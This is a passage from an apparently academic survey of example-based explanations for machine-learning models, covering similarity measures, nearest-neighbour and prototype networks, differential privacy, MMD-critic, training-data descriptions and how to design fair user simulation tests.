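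Comparing contributions instead of raw embeddings can change which training example is closest. Suppose a fish photograph has the embedding (3, 3), where the first number tracks stripes and the second blue water, and the last layer weights them by 2 and 0.1. One training image has the embedding (3, 0) and another has (1, 3). The second is closer in the raw embedding, at a distance of 2 compared with 3. Multiplying by the weights gives contributions of (6, 0.3) for the photograph, (6, 0) for the first training image and (2, 0.3) for the second. The first is now closer, at a distance of 0.3 compared with 4, because it matches the photograph on stripes, which contributed most to the output.

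Even a good twin has no effect on the output. The neighbours' labels may disagree with the network's prediction, and the weighting only approximates what the network computes. Keane and Kenny's definition explicitly assigns prediction to the network and explanation to the case-based part. They checked 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct twin systems, partly because in many other hybrids the network supplied features and the case-based part made the prediction.

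### Choosing a measure of similarity

Distance between embeddings is only one way to rank training examples. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on images, text and tables, using three tests that they regard as minimum requirements:

- **Random model.** Rank the training examples once with the trained network and once with an untrained one. If the rankings agree, the measure ignores what the model learned.
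- **Same class.** The top example should have the label that the model gave the input.
- **Same subclass.** Merge the classes at random into two groups and train a model to tell the groups apart. The top example for a cat should still be a cat, not just another member of the cat's group.

Some of the measures use the cosine, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. The last two columns give the average share of inputs that passed.

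| Measure | Random model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine between last-layer embeddings | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine between loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Influence functions did badly because they returned the same few outliers with very large gradients for every input. Cosine similarity cancels the size of the gradient, so it doesn't favor these outliers. The top examples from influence functions shouldn't be captioned "similar images", though this doesn't mean the method is bad at estimating influence.

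Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine between gradients. Its near-perfect score on the same-class test is less impressive than it looks, though, and their own derivation shows why. For a classifier with a single trained layer on top of fixed embeddings, the measure splits into two factors:

cosine of gradients = cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′)

Here h and h′ are the two embeddings. The residual r lists the model's probability for each class, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the labelled class. In the dog-and-fish classifier, a photograph labelled "fish" with a 90% probability of fish has the residual (−0.1, 0.1), with fish listed first. One labelled "dog" with a 20% probability of fish has (0.2, −0.2). The first factor is therefore exactly 1 for any two images with the same label and −1 for any two with different labels. The second factor is never negative because the embeddings in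 that network contain no negative numbers.

The measure uses the model's predicted class as the new photograph's label. With two classes, it therefore discards the training images with the other label and ranks the rest by embedding similarity, which guarantees that it passes the same-class test. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual factor alone scored around chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient helps there.

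This filtering could mislead users. If the classifier labels a dog as a fish, the gradient measure will return the closest match among the fish, making the wrong label look well supported. An ordinary search over embeddings might return several dogs and reveal the error. Hanawa and colleagues have the opposite worry, that people will reject a correct output if the example beside it has another label. Both concerns seem reasonable, but a test that rewards examples for matching the model's label addresses only the second.

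### Letting the neighbours vote

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to the input and counts their labels:

share for class c = (number of the k nearest examples labelled c) / k

The output is the most common class among the k nearest neighbours. If k is 10 and seven of the neighbours are fish, the output is "fish" with a share of 0.7. Some versions give closer neighbours more weight.

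Comparing raw pixels works poorly for photographs, so modern versions take the embedding from a trained network and replace only its final step. Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built such a system for electrocardiograms. A network trained on 81,123 single heartbeats supplies the embedding. The prediction can be the most common label among the nearest stored heartbeats, in which case the doctor sees the same heartbeats that determined the prediction.

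Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, did the same for language models that classify text. They trained each model as usual and then put a simple classifier in place of its last layer. They tried three kinds:

- a nearest-neighbour vote
- a decision tree, which sends the input through a series of threshold tests and takes a majority vote among the training examples that ended up in the same place
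- a clustering method, which groups the training examples and gives the input the label of the nearest group

In all three, a known set of training examples determines the output. But the wrapper replaces the original classifier and can disagree with it, so its examples are faithful only to the wrapper's outputs. If a company deployed the original network but displayed the wrapper's neighbours, it would again be using post-hoc retrieval.

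These methods lose little accuracy. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) used 20 neighbours and ResNet-50 embeddings. The text results in the table come from Su and colleagues' nearest-neighbour wrapper on the language model DeBERTa.

| Task | Original network | Nearest-neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 74.8% |
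| Photographs of 200 bird species | 85.8% | 85.5% |
| Toxic or harmless statements | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.8% | 91.0% |

On images unlike the training data, the vote did slightly better than the network. When Nguyen and colleagues added a patch designed to make ResNet-50 label everything a toaster, the network got 55.0% right and the vote 59.3%. Su and colleagues' clustering method replaced the training set with two or three group centres and lost at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. Dong and colleagues matched the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten neighbours, but only with embeddings from certain layers.

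The explanation can still become less faithful when it is displayed. Su and colleagues point out that a vote among many examples is hard to read, while showing only some of them hides part of the decision. Using fewer examples would solve both problems but may reduce accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, 20 images vote, but the user sees at most five, all from the winning class. The interface shows that class's share of the vote as a confidence score, but not the images that voted for other classes.

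Users can also easily overestimate how much the displayed neighbours matter. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change the vote. They found one for every test input, but the median size was 211 examples for toxic language and about 78 for the sentence task. Their search removed examples greedily, so smaller sets may exist. But removing the five examples on the screen would often leave the output unchanged, because the next-nearest ones would take their place. Each neighbour that voted did contribute to the decision, but when k is larger than one, removing any single neighbour usually would not change the output.

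### Comparing parts with prototypes

Searching the whole training set for every input can be slow, and two photographs may resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the label. Part-prototype networks instead compare pieces of the input with a limited number of stored pieces. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

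1. A standard image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one for each patch.
2. The program compares every patch with each of 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the score of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up, which gives a total for each species. The highest total wins.

The score of a prototype p is

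s(p) = the largest value, over all patches z, of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + c)]

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two embeddings and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The closer the best patch is, the higher the score. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954, while the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. If c is negligible, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

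With m prototypes, the total for a species is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where w₁ is the weight that connects the first prototype to that species. A user can read this like a score sheet. A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker got 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing, and those numbers, once weighted, went into the total that decided the label.

Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. Besides the usual loss, it adds a penalty when a photograph has no patch near any prototype of its own species, or has a patch near a prototype of another species. Next, the program replaces each prototype with the embedding of the closest real patch from a training photograph of the same species. Finally, it refits the weights and pushes those that count against a species towards zero, so that most of the evidence takes the form "this looks like that".

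In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a user would then have three times as many prototypes to look at.

### What the embedding hides

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, call case-based reasoning intrinsically interpretable because a system that uses it can show the cases behind its solution. That description fits their own test system, which estimates whether someone leaving a pub is over the drink-drive limit by comparing drinkers on five equally weighted attributes, such as the amount drunk and the length of the visit. Anyone could check by hand why the system counts one drinker as similar to another.

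With a learned embedding, nobody can do this. The comparison does take part in the decision, and anyone can check the vote, but the network that determines what counts as similar is as opaque as before. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this network matters by classifying birds with a neighbour vote over the same bird photographs, using two different embeddings. The vote was right 54.7% of the time with an embedding from a network trained on ImageNet, and 85.5% with one trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Those wildlife photographs accounted for most of the difference, but none of them could appear among the neighbours.

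The neighbours retrieved also depend on the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues retrieved neighbours for one photograph of a blue car from different layers of the same network. Early layers returned images with similar colours and textures, middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights, and some neighbours from the last layers hardly resembled the car. Each set correctly shows which images the network represents as similar at that layer, so a user who sees one set should know which layer it came from.

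Su and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their removal experiment. They took examples out of the vote but kept the embedding, which the network had learned from all the data, including those examples. Their result therefore shows the effect of deleting the examples from the stored list, but deleting them before training could have a different effect.

### Matches that make no sense to people

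ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the network's measure of similarity matching the user's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image parts that look alike to people are also similar by the network's measure, and whether the reverse holds.

They first looked for image patches that match according to the network but not to people. They took an image of a correctly classified bird and added noise too faint to see, adjusting it until a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach better than its head. The network still classified the species correctly. For a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, they moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of the 200 images tested.

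This attack requires someone who wants to fool the system, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Their other experiment is more worrying because the problem it shows could happen by accident. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. The ResNet-18 version got 80.2% right on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but 44.8% on the uncompressed originals. The prototype scores also fell sharply on the originals, although the pictures looked the same.

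The network had learned to rely on compression, a spurious signal, but this was not visible in the explanations, which still showed a patch of one bird beside a patch of another. If one hospital's scanner leaves traces on its images and that hospital treats most of the severe cases, a prototype network could match those traces while the screen shows two similar-looking tumours.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Randomly compressing images during training worked much better against the JPEG problem. After this training, accuracy was 74.7% with compression and 76.3% without, and the scores were more stable. However, a developer has to suspect that compression is a problem before adding it to the training.

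Another reply is to explain the match itself. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures the importance of characteristics such as hue, texture and contrast to a prototype's score, and finds that different images can match the same prototype for different reasons. This is useful, especially when a match looks odd, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model designed not to need one. The method can also test only characteristics chosen in advance, which probably would not have included JPEG traces.

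ProtoPNet can also show the wrong location for a match. It draws a rectangle around the pixels where a prototype scores highest, but each cell of its 7 × 7 grid also takes in information from outside its own patch. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) measures this by changing the image and checking whether the map of scores stays consistent. Adding a term to the training loss made the maps more consistent.

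Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found a simpler fault in the display. Some prototypes responded to the background, but the rectangle also included part of the subject, so viewers would assume the subject had caused the match. Davoodi and colleagues instead drew a tight outline around the strongest responses, which made the background matches visible. This fix is easy, and there seems to be no reason not to use it.

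Later designs have not solved the main problem. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models and still lists the unclear meaning of similarity scores among the open challenges. Some newer models show several patches for each prototype, which makes the common pattern easier to guess, and one separates colour from other features but leaves shape and texture mixed together. Since 42 of the 53 papers concern images, it is even less clear what a good prototype would be for text or sensor readings.

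### Which shared property mattered

Even if the example took part in the decision, the embedding is sound and the match looks sensible, the user still has to work out which similarities between the example and the input mattered. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores.

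A classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training photograph of a tiger. A user might conclude that the model recognises the cat family, or that it treats striped fur as a sign of a carnivore, and the photograph fits both conclusions. If the classifier then wrongly labels a lion as a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger, the user will probably read the tiger as a contrast and ask why the model treats the lion differently. Whether the user takes the photograph to show a similarity or a difference, it doesn't identify the property involved.

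A wrong guess here can lead the user to mispredict the model. Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if the user's picture of the model stays consistent with the model's later behaviour. A user who settled on the cat family would wrongly expect the model to call the lion a carnivore. Settling on stripes would give the right prediction for the lion, but the user would then also expect the model to call a zebra a carnivore, which may or may not be true.

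This is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often people guess wrong. Showing more examples should help, since a tiger, a panther and a house cat together make stripes a less likely answer. But a larger set of examples can still have several properties in common. Dong and colleagues looked at the ten neighbours of their blue car, noticed that six were blue and that all had visible wheels, and concluded that colour mattered less than structure. That is plausible, but they inferred it from looking at the pictures, and the network may have used something nobody noticed.

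Changing the input is a better way to find out. Repainting the car red and repeating the vote would test whether colour mattered. Jacovi and colleagues likewise recommend letting users test their guesses on new inputs, using the example as a starting point. This advice applies to both post-hoc neighbours and case-based models, because users who know that a comparison decided the output still don't know which property made the two images similar.

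### When training limits what one example can do

Some developers deliberately train a model so that no single example can change it much. They usually do this for privacy, because a model that depends heavily on one patient's record may reveal something about that patient. Differential privacy turns this aim into a mathematical guarantee. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models. Training is ε-differentially private if

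P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

The probabilities come from randomness in the training procedure. At each training step, a common method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. This greatly reduces the effect of an outlier whose huge gradient would dominate an ordinary influence ranking. Practical versions of the bound usually add a very small constant to the right-hand side.

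The bound covers everything the model does, including its label for one photograph. Suppose ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.105, and training on the full data produces a model that labels a certain photograph "fish" with probability 80%. Applying the bound in both directions to "fish" and to "not fish" shows that the probability would stay between about 78% and 82% if any single training image were removed. Captioning a training image "because of this" would therefore be misleading, since the model would almost certainly have behaved the same way without it.

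This rules out less as ε grows. At ε = 1, the same calculation gives a range of about 46% to 93%, so one image could matter a good deal. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the bound places almost no limit on a single output, although each example's actual influence may still be small.

The one-nearest-neighbour model cannot meet the bound at any ε. It outputs 2 with probability 1 when (2, 2) is in the data and with probability 0 when that example is missing. The bound fails because multiplying 0 by any finite factor still gives 0, which is less than 1.

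The guarantee also weakens for groups of examples. If two datasets differ in ten examples, the factor becomes e^(10ε), so ten images at ε = 0.1 could together have as much effect as one image at ε = 1. A privately trained model can therefore still learn that clownfish have stripes if many photographs show it. An accurate explanation of its output would refer to the whole group of photographs, and any clownfish shown to the user would only be an illustration.

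A search could still find similar training images after the decision, and it would be accurate to label them "similar". But showing users real training photographs would disclose the data that the private training was meant to protect. The developer would have to show public or artificial images instead. These could illustrate what the model learned, but they would not be the examples it learned from.

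## Describing a whole model through selected examples or a summary of its data

Nobody can look through 50,000 training photographs to learn how a model behaves, so a global explanation has to be much shorter than the training data. It can show a small selection of examples, or describe the training set in words and statistics instead.

### Covering the data with a few examples

Suppose the training data are four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a user has time to look at two. A good pair should leave every point close to one that the user has seen. To measure this, find each point's similarity to the most similar member of the chosen set S, then add up the results:

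coverage(S) = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Here m₁ is the first point's similarity to its best match in S, and so on. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula as one measure of how well a set represents the training data. If similarity is exp(−distance), a point has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.37 to a point one unit away and almost 0 to a point ten units away.

| Points shown | Best match for 0 | For 1 | For 2 | For 10 | Coverage |
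|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.74 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 2.37 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 2.74 |

The best single point is 1, since no other point has coverage above about 1.50. The best point to add is 10, which raises coverage by 1.00. Adding 0 would raise it by only 0.63, because 1 already partly covers 0.

Choosing one point at a time like this is called greedy selection. With thousands of examples, there are too many possible sets to check, but greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. It usually does much better, and here it finds the best pair.

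### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, choose prototypes with a different formula. Their method, MMD-critic, looks for a set whose overall distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. It measures the gap by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD²(S) = (average similarity within the data) − 2 · (average similarity between the data and S) + (average similarity within S)

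The averages run over all pairs, including each point paired with itself. The first term is the same for every S. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

For the four points, MMD² is 0.49 with 1 as the only prototype, 0.23 with 0 and 1, and 0.17 with 1 and 10. Greedy selection therefore again picks 1 and then 10. But the pair 0 and 2, which leaves out the outlier, also scores 0.17, because MMD compares proportions. The point at 10 is a quarter of the data, so its share is off by a quarter whether it makes up half of the prototypes or none. In a large dataset with few prototypes, MMD will often leave rare examples out.

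Kim and colleagues worry that people who see only typical examples will overgeneralise, so they add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. The method finds them with what is known as the witness function:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

If 1 is the only prototype, f is 0.25 at 10 but only 0.01 at 0 and 2, so 10 is the obvious criticism. MMD-critic picks the points where f is furthest from zero in either direction, and an extra term favors criticisms that differ from one another.

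When Kim and colleagues applied this to ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. It isn't clear how much the method adds to ordinary outlier detection. A NIPS reviewer of the paper (2016) complained that the experiments didn't compare it with any outlier method, and Kim and colleagues listed that comparison as future work.

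The 63% guarantee also holds for MMD, but only under strict conditions, which Jitkrittum (2017) sets out in slides. With four points, any two different points must have a similarity below about 1/85. Neighbouring points here have a similarity of 0.37, so the guarantee doesn't apply, though greedy selection may still work well.

### The pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested whether the selected images help people learn categories. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and one new photograph. The participant had to say which group the new animal belonged to, as quickly and accurately as possible. Four men took part, and each answered 21 questions, three of them for practice. The design varied which images represented the groups and balanced the order in which participants met the four versions. Jitkrittum reproduces the results:

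| Images representing the groups | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Random selection of the same size | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| Full collection, at least 100 images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |

A careful selection seems to beat a random one, and seeing everything was slower and no more accurate. But four participants (three, according to Kim and colleagues' talk slides) are too few to establish any of these differences, especially the one between prototypes alone and prototypes with criticisms. Criticisms also made people slower. Another NIPS reviewer noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much, and the pilot could not rule this out.

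More importantly, the correct answer was the animal's actual group. No classifier made any predictions, so the pilot did not test whether people could predict a model's output. At most, it suggests that prototypes and criticisms help people understand a dataset.

### When a selection describes the model

The coverage calculation used no model, so the pair 1 and 10 describes only the data. The same formula can describe a particular model if we measure similarity using that model's embeddings.

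Suppose the points are numbers of missed payments, and a lender's program treats everyone with at least one missed payment alike. Its embedding is 0 for a person with none and 1 for everyone else. If we measure distance between embeddings, the points 1, 2 and 10 become identical. The pair 1 and 10 now has a coverage of 3.37, because it represents the person with no missed payments poorly. The pair 0 and 1, which was worse before, now has the maximum coverage of 4. A user who sees those two people and the program's decision for each has some chance of noticing that the program separates people with no missed payments from those with any, but might still wrongly assume that ten missed payments count more heavily than one.

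Bhatt and colleagues left ordinary prototypes out of their comparisons because these don't depend on the model. The dog prototypes are an intermediate case. Kim and colleagues measured similarity between the photographs with embeddings from a trained image network, so the selection partly reflects what that network learned. The prototypes would tell us little about a different classifier trained on the same photographs. In their talk slides, Kim and colleagues suggest using similarity measures that depend on the model to extend the method to evaluating models.

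Even then, the prototypes only show which inputs a model represents as similar. Unlike the stored patches in a prototype network, they play no part in computing any output.

### Choosing a set by its total influence

A selection can also depend on the model through influence. Bhatt and colleagues score each training example by how much removing it would change some overall quantity, such as the loss across the whole dataset. The highest-scoring examples are often nearly the same, so they choose the set S with the largest value of

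(sum of the influence scores in S) + γ · (diversity of S)

where γ sets how much diversity counts. Suppose the points 0, 1, 2 and 10 have influence scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and coverage serves as the measure of diversity. If γ is 0, the best pair is 0 and 1. If γ is 1, the pair 1 and 10 wins by 3.64 to 3.47. The switch happens at about γ = 0.54. Nothing about the model determines γ, so what the user sees depends partly on a developer's preference.

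In their main experiments, Bhatt and colleagues use a simpler diversity term that only penalises similarity among the chosen examples, which makes them more varied but not more typical. RelatIF ranks outliers lower, whereas this method will show several different outliers if they are the most influential examples. That may be the right result if outliers did shape the model, but users shouldn't take them for typical training data.

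The formula also assumes that the influences of individual points can be added together, which is only approximately true. In the three-point line from earlier, removing (1, 1) raises the prediction at x = 2.2 by 0.109, and removing (2, 2) raises it by 0.566. The sum is 0.675, but removing both points raises the prediction by 0.786. Bhatt and colleagues found that adding influence estimates works well if the set is not too large.

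The choice of which quantity to measure influence on matters more. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier fitted to five points from two groups of people, then refitted after adding a harmful sixth point. The new classifier labelled five of the six correctly, but its unfairness rose from 0 to 1. (They measured unfairness by adding the gap between the groups in accuracy on positive cases to the gap on negative cases, so the maximum is 2.) An outlier that the classifier labelled correctly had the most influence on the loss, while the harmful point had the most influence on unfairness. Both results are accurate, so a user who is shown "the most influential examples" needs to know which quantity they influenced.

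Bhatt and colleagues report that diverse influential examples helped people predict a model's behaviour better than examples selected by earlier methods. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* addresses how to choose a small set of examples to explain a single language-model output.

### Grouping examples by the behaviour they support

A list of influential examples doesn't show which of them contribute to the same behaviour. A model might recognise some cats by their faces and others by their fur, relying on different training images for each. Clustering can separate these behaviours if it groups inputs by which training examples influenced the model's predictions on them, instead of by how the inputs look.

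Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to describe a whole model. When two images have datamodels with similar weights, the model's predictions on them depend on much the same training data. The researchers clustered the images within each CIFAR-10 class by these weights and found groups of images with distinctive visual features in common. The clustering did not use the images' appearance, so this is decent evidence that the model learned separate subtypes within a class.

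*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test examples in a similar way and aims for all the errors in a group to have the same cause. In the paper's example, a program that detects hip fractures is used at a new hospital. A good grouping would separate errors caused by relying on traces of the old hospital's scanner from errors on kinds of patient missing from the training data.

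Comparing full lists of influence scores would be slow, because each list has an entry for every training example. Wang and colleagues instead compress each example's gradient into a short list of numbers μ, using an approximation of the inverse Hessian, so that

influence of z on z_test ≈ μ(z)ᵀ μ(z_test)

If two test examples have similar short lists, every training example must have a similar influence on both. The method then groups the test examples by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on their short lists. A developer can ask for a fixed number of groups, or for any group above a certain size whose accuracy falls below a threshold. Training examples that pushed the model towards a group's errors can then help explain that group.

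For a model's last layer, this grouping compares embeddings and residuals, as Hanawa and colleagues' gradient measure does, but it also takes their size into account. The residual is almost zero when the model is confident and correct, so this method probably reveals more about a model's mistakes than about its strengths.

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) interviewed six developers and ran a scenario-based study with 31 participants. It reports that grouping training examples was one of the new tasks developers would find useful.

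### Describing the training set instead of showing it

With all these methods, the user has to work out what the examples have in common. A description can state this directly, such as that 80% of the people in a dataset are men, which a handful of photographs would not reliably show.

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed descriptions of a model's training data for the general public. They started from datasheets, a standard form of documentation that dataset creators write for machine-learning specialists. Their version has questions and answers in five categories: how the data were collected, the demographics of the people in them, recommended uses, known problems and general information.

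In the first of two studies, Anik and Bunt interviewed 17 people, only two of them machine-learning experts, and showed them an early version of the explanation. Sixteen said such explanations could affect their trust in a system. Fourteen thought the explanation covered enough, while three found it too shallow. One expert feared that listing known problems would make people complain whether or not the system was fair. Nine of the 17 had not known that machine-learning systems could have fairness problems, so even basic information about the data may be new to many users. Anik and Bunt then added detail to most answers and dropped the questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants had understood but not found useful.

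In the second study, 27 people read explanations for four fictional systems. Nine had some training in machine learning, eight had a computing or engineering background but no such training, and ten had neither. The explanations for a bail system and a system that recognises facial expressions contained red flags, such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and past problems with the data. Those for a university admissions system and a system that recognises speakers described fairly balanced data. Participants rated each system after reading its explanation, and the table gives the median ratings.

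| Rating | Scale | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1–7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 5 | 4 |
| Explanation gave ideas about the data | 1–7 | 6 | 6 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, and expertise did not significantly affect any rating. In interviews, 22 participants said that the content of the explanations had affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more merely because an explanation existed, which is worrying because a company could exploit this by publishing a description of bad data. Eighteen named demographics as the most influential information. Twenty-one felt that the explanations helped them judge fairness, while six wanted more information. Three of those six, all experts, asked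 how the system reached its decisions.

The ratings suggest that people notice red flags in training data and adjust their opinions, but the same two systems always had the red flags. People may simply be less comfortable with a program that recommends bail decisions than with one that recognises voices, whatever its training data. The study also had no group without explanations. And because the systems were fictional and showed no outputs, nobody could check whether participants' trust was justified. One participant reasoned that an admissions model trained mostly on Canadian applicants would be biased towards Canadians, a sensible guess that only testing the model could confirm.

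### How more detail can mislead

Anik and Bunt (2024) later came closer to measuring understanding in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*. They asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a narrative or as questions and answers. The format affected both what people focused on and how accurate their criticisms were. The same information can therefore work differently in another format, which makes it harder to defend any general claim about whether dataset descriptions help.

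*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) then compared short and detailed descriptions in a study with 32 people. Participants preferred the detailed versions and reported more trust, fairness and understanding with them, although reading them took more mental effort. Hiding the details until the user asked for them did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

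Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, warn that these results, which seem to favor detail, could also be a sign of harm. Both versions had the same core content, so people's greater trust in the system did not come from better news about its data. They may have felt they understood the system without understanding it much better. Some participants read only parts of the detailed versions, possibly the parts that fitted their first impressions. Anik and Bunt tried to measure real understanding through the accuracy of people's criticisms, but they consider this a weak measure because people can draw different and defensible conclusions from the same facts.

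They suggest warning labels about what an explanation cannot do. A description of training data might include a note that it helps readers judge what the data cover, but not whether an individual decision is correct or fair. This seems worth doing because it takes little effort and describes a real limit, though they have not tested whether such labels work.

### Judging fairness from one past case

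Descriptions of training data did fairly well on perceived fairness, but explaining a decision with a similar past case did worse. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *"It's reducing a human being to a percentage"*, compared four explanations of automated decisions. These gave the weight of each input, how much an input would have to change to alter the decision, statistics about people in the same demographic groups, or a similar case from the training data. Participants who got the past case rated the decision less appropriate and the process less fair, most consistently when compared with the explanation of what would change the decision. In a loan scenario, they also thought the outcome less deserved.

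This effect appeared mainly when the same person saw several kinds of explanation. People may therefore find a past case acceptable until they learn what else they could have been told. The comparison would make the gaps in a past case obvious, since one similar borrower doesn't show which facts mattered or whether the lender treated other similar borrowers the same way.

In *Explaining models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tried the same four kinds of explanation on a single model. According to Anik and Bunt, the two global explanations, input weights and demographic statistics, raised perceived fairness more than the others. They could also help people find fairness problems that affected the whole model. This was partly why Anik and Bunt described the whole training set.

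These experiments don't show that a dataset description is fairer or more informative than a past case, because Binns and Dodge varied the kind of explanation, while Anik and Bunt kept the kind the same and varied how good the data looked. Perceived fairness is also a poor target by itself, because if a lender really does treat applicants arbitrarily, a useful explanation can lower its fairness rating.

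### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, developers report the types of data, their size in broad ranges, the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. They also report whether they used data from users or text generated by other models, but they do not have to list individual documents. A user could reasonably guess from such a summary that a model will do better in a language or subject that makes up much of its data. The user could not tell whether a particular article was in the data, how much weight any source had in training, or whether a source affected a given answer, and would learn almost nothing about how the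 model will behave on a particular question.

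## Whether examples help users predict the model

A few well-chosen training examples might teach people more about a model's behaviour than a summary of its data would. Simulation tests can check whether they do, but several common mistakes in designing these tests make almost any explanation look useful.

### Designing a fair test

Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and researchers want to know whether nearest neighbours help people predict its output. They show people a new review next to three similar training reviews, all labelled "positive", and ask how the program will label the new one. Most people will answer "positive" and most will be right, but they will only have copied the label.

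Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and for testing. In a sound forward test, people first study examples with explanations and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs without explanations. Otherwise, an explanation could leak the answer without containing any information about the model's reasons, as Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluating Explanations*. For example, it could highlight the first word of a text whenever the output is negative and the second word whenever it is positive, and anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every output correctly.

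The test also needs a baseline in which people see the same items without explanations, since they can learn a lot from inputs and outputs alone. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, showed this with a network that distinguished two kinds of animal built from blocks. The animals differed in leg position, but the researchers had also made colour and block shape partly predictive. They asked 240 people which attributes mattered to the network. One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted by how strongly the network favoured one animal or the other. This group did better than people who saw explanations based on automatically discovered concepts. It did about as well as people who saw images altered to change the network's output, although the altered images made some attributes easier to identify.

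This baseline is especially important for example-based explanations because the control group also sees examples. The test therefore measures whether people learn more from the selected examples than from ordinary examples shown with the model's outputs.

The test should include as many of the model's wrong outputs as correct ones, so that people can't score well just by knowing the right labels. People should also have to answer every question, or an explanation that covers only a few easy cases will look better than it is.

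### Prototypes and altered inputs

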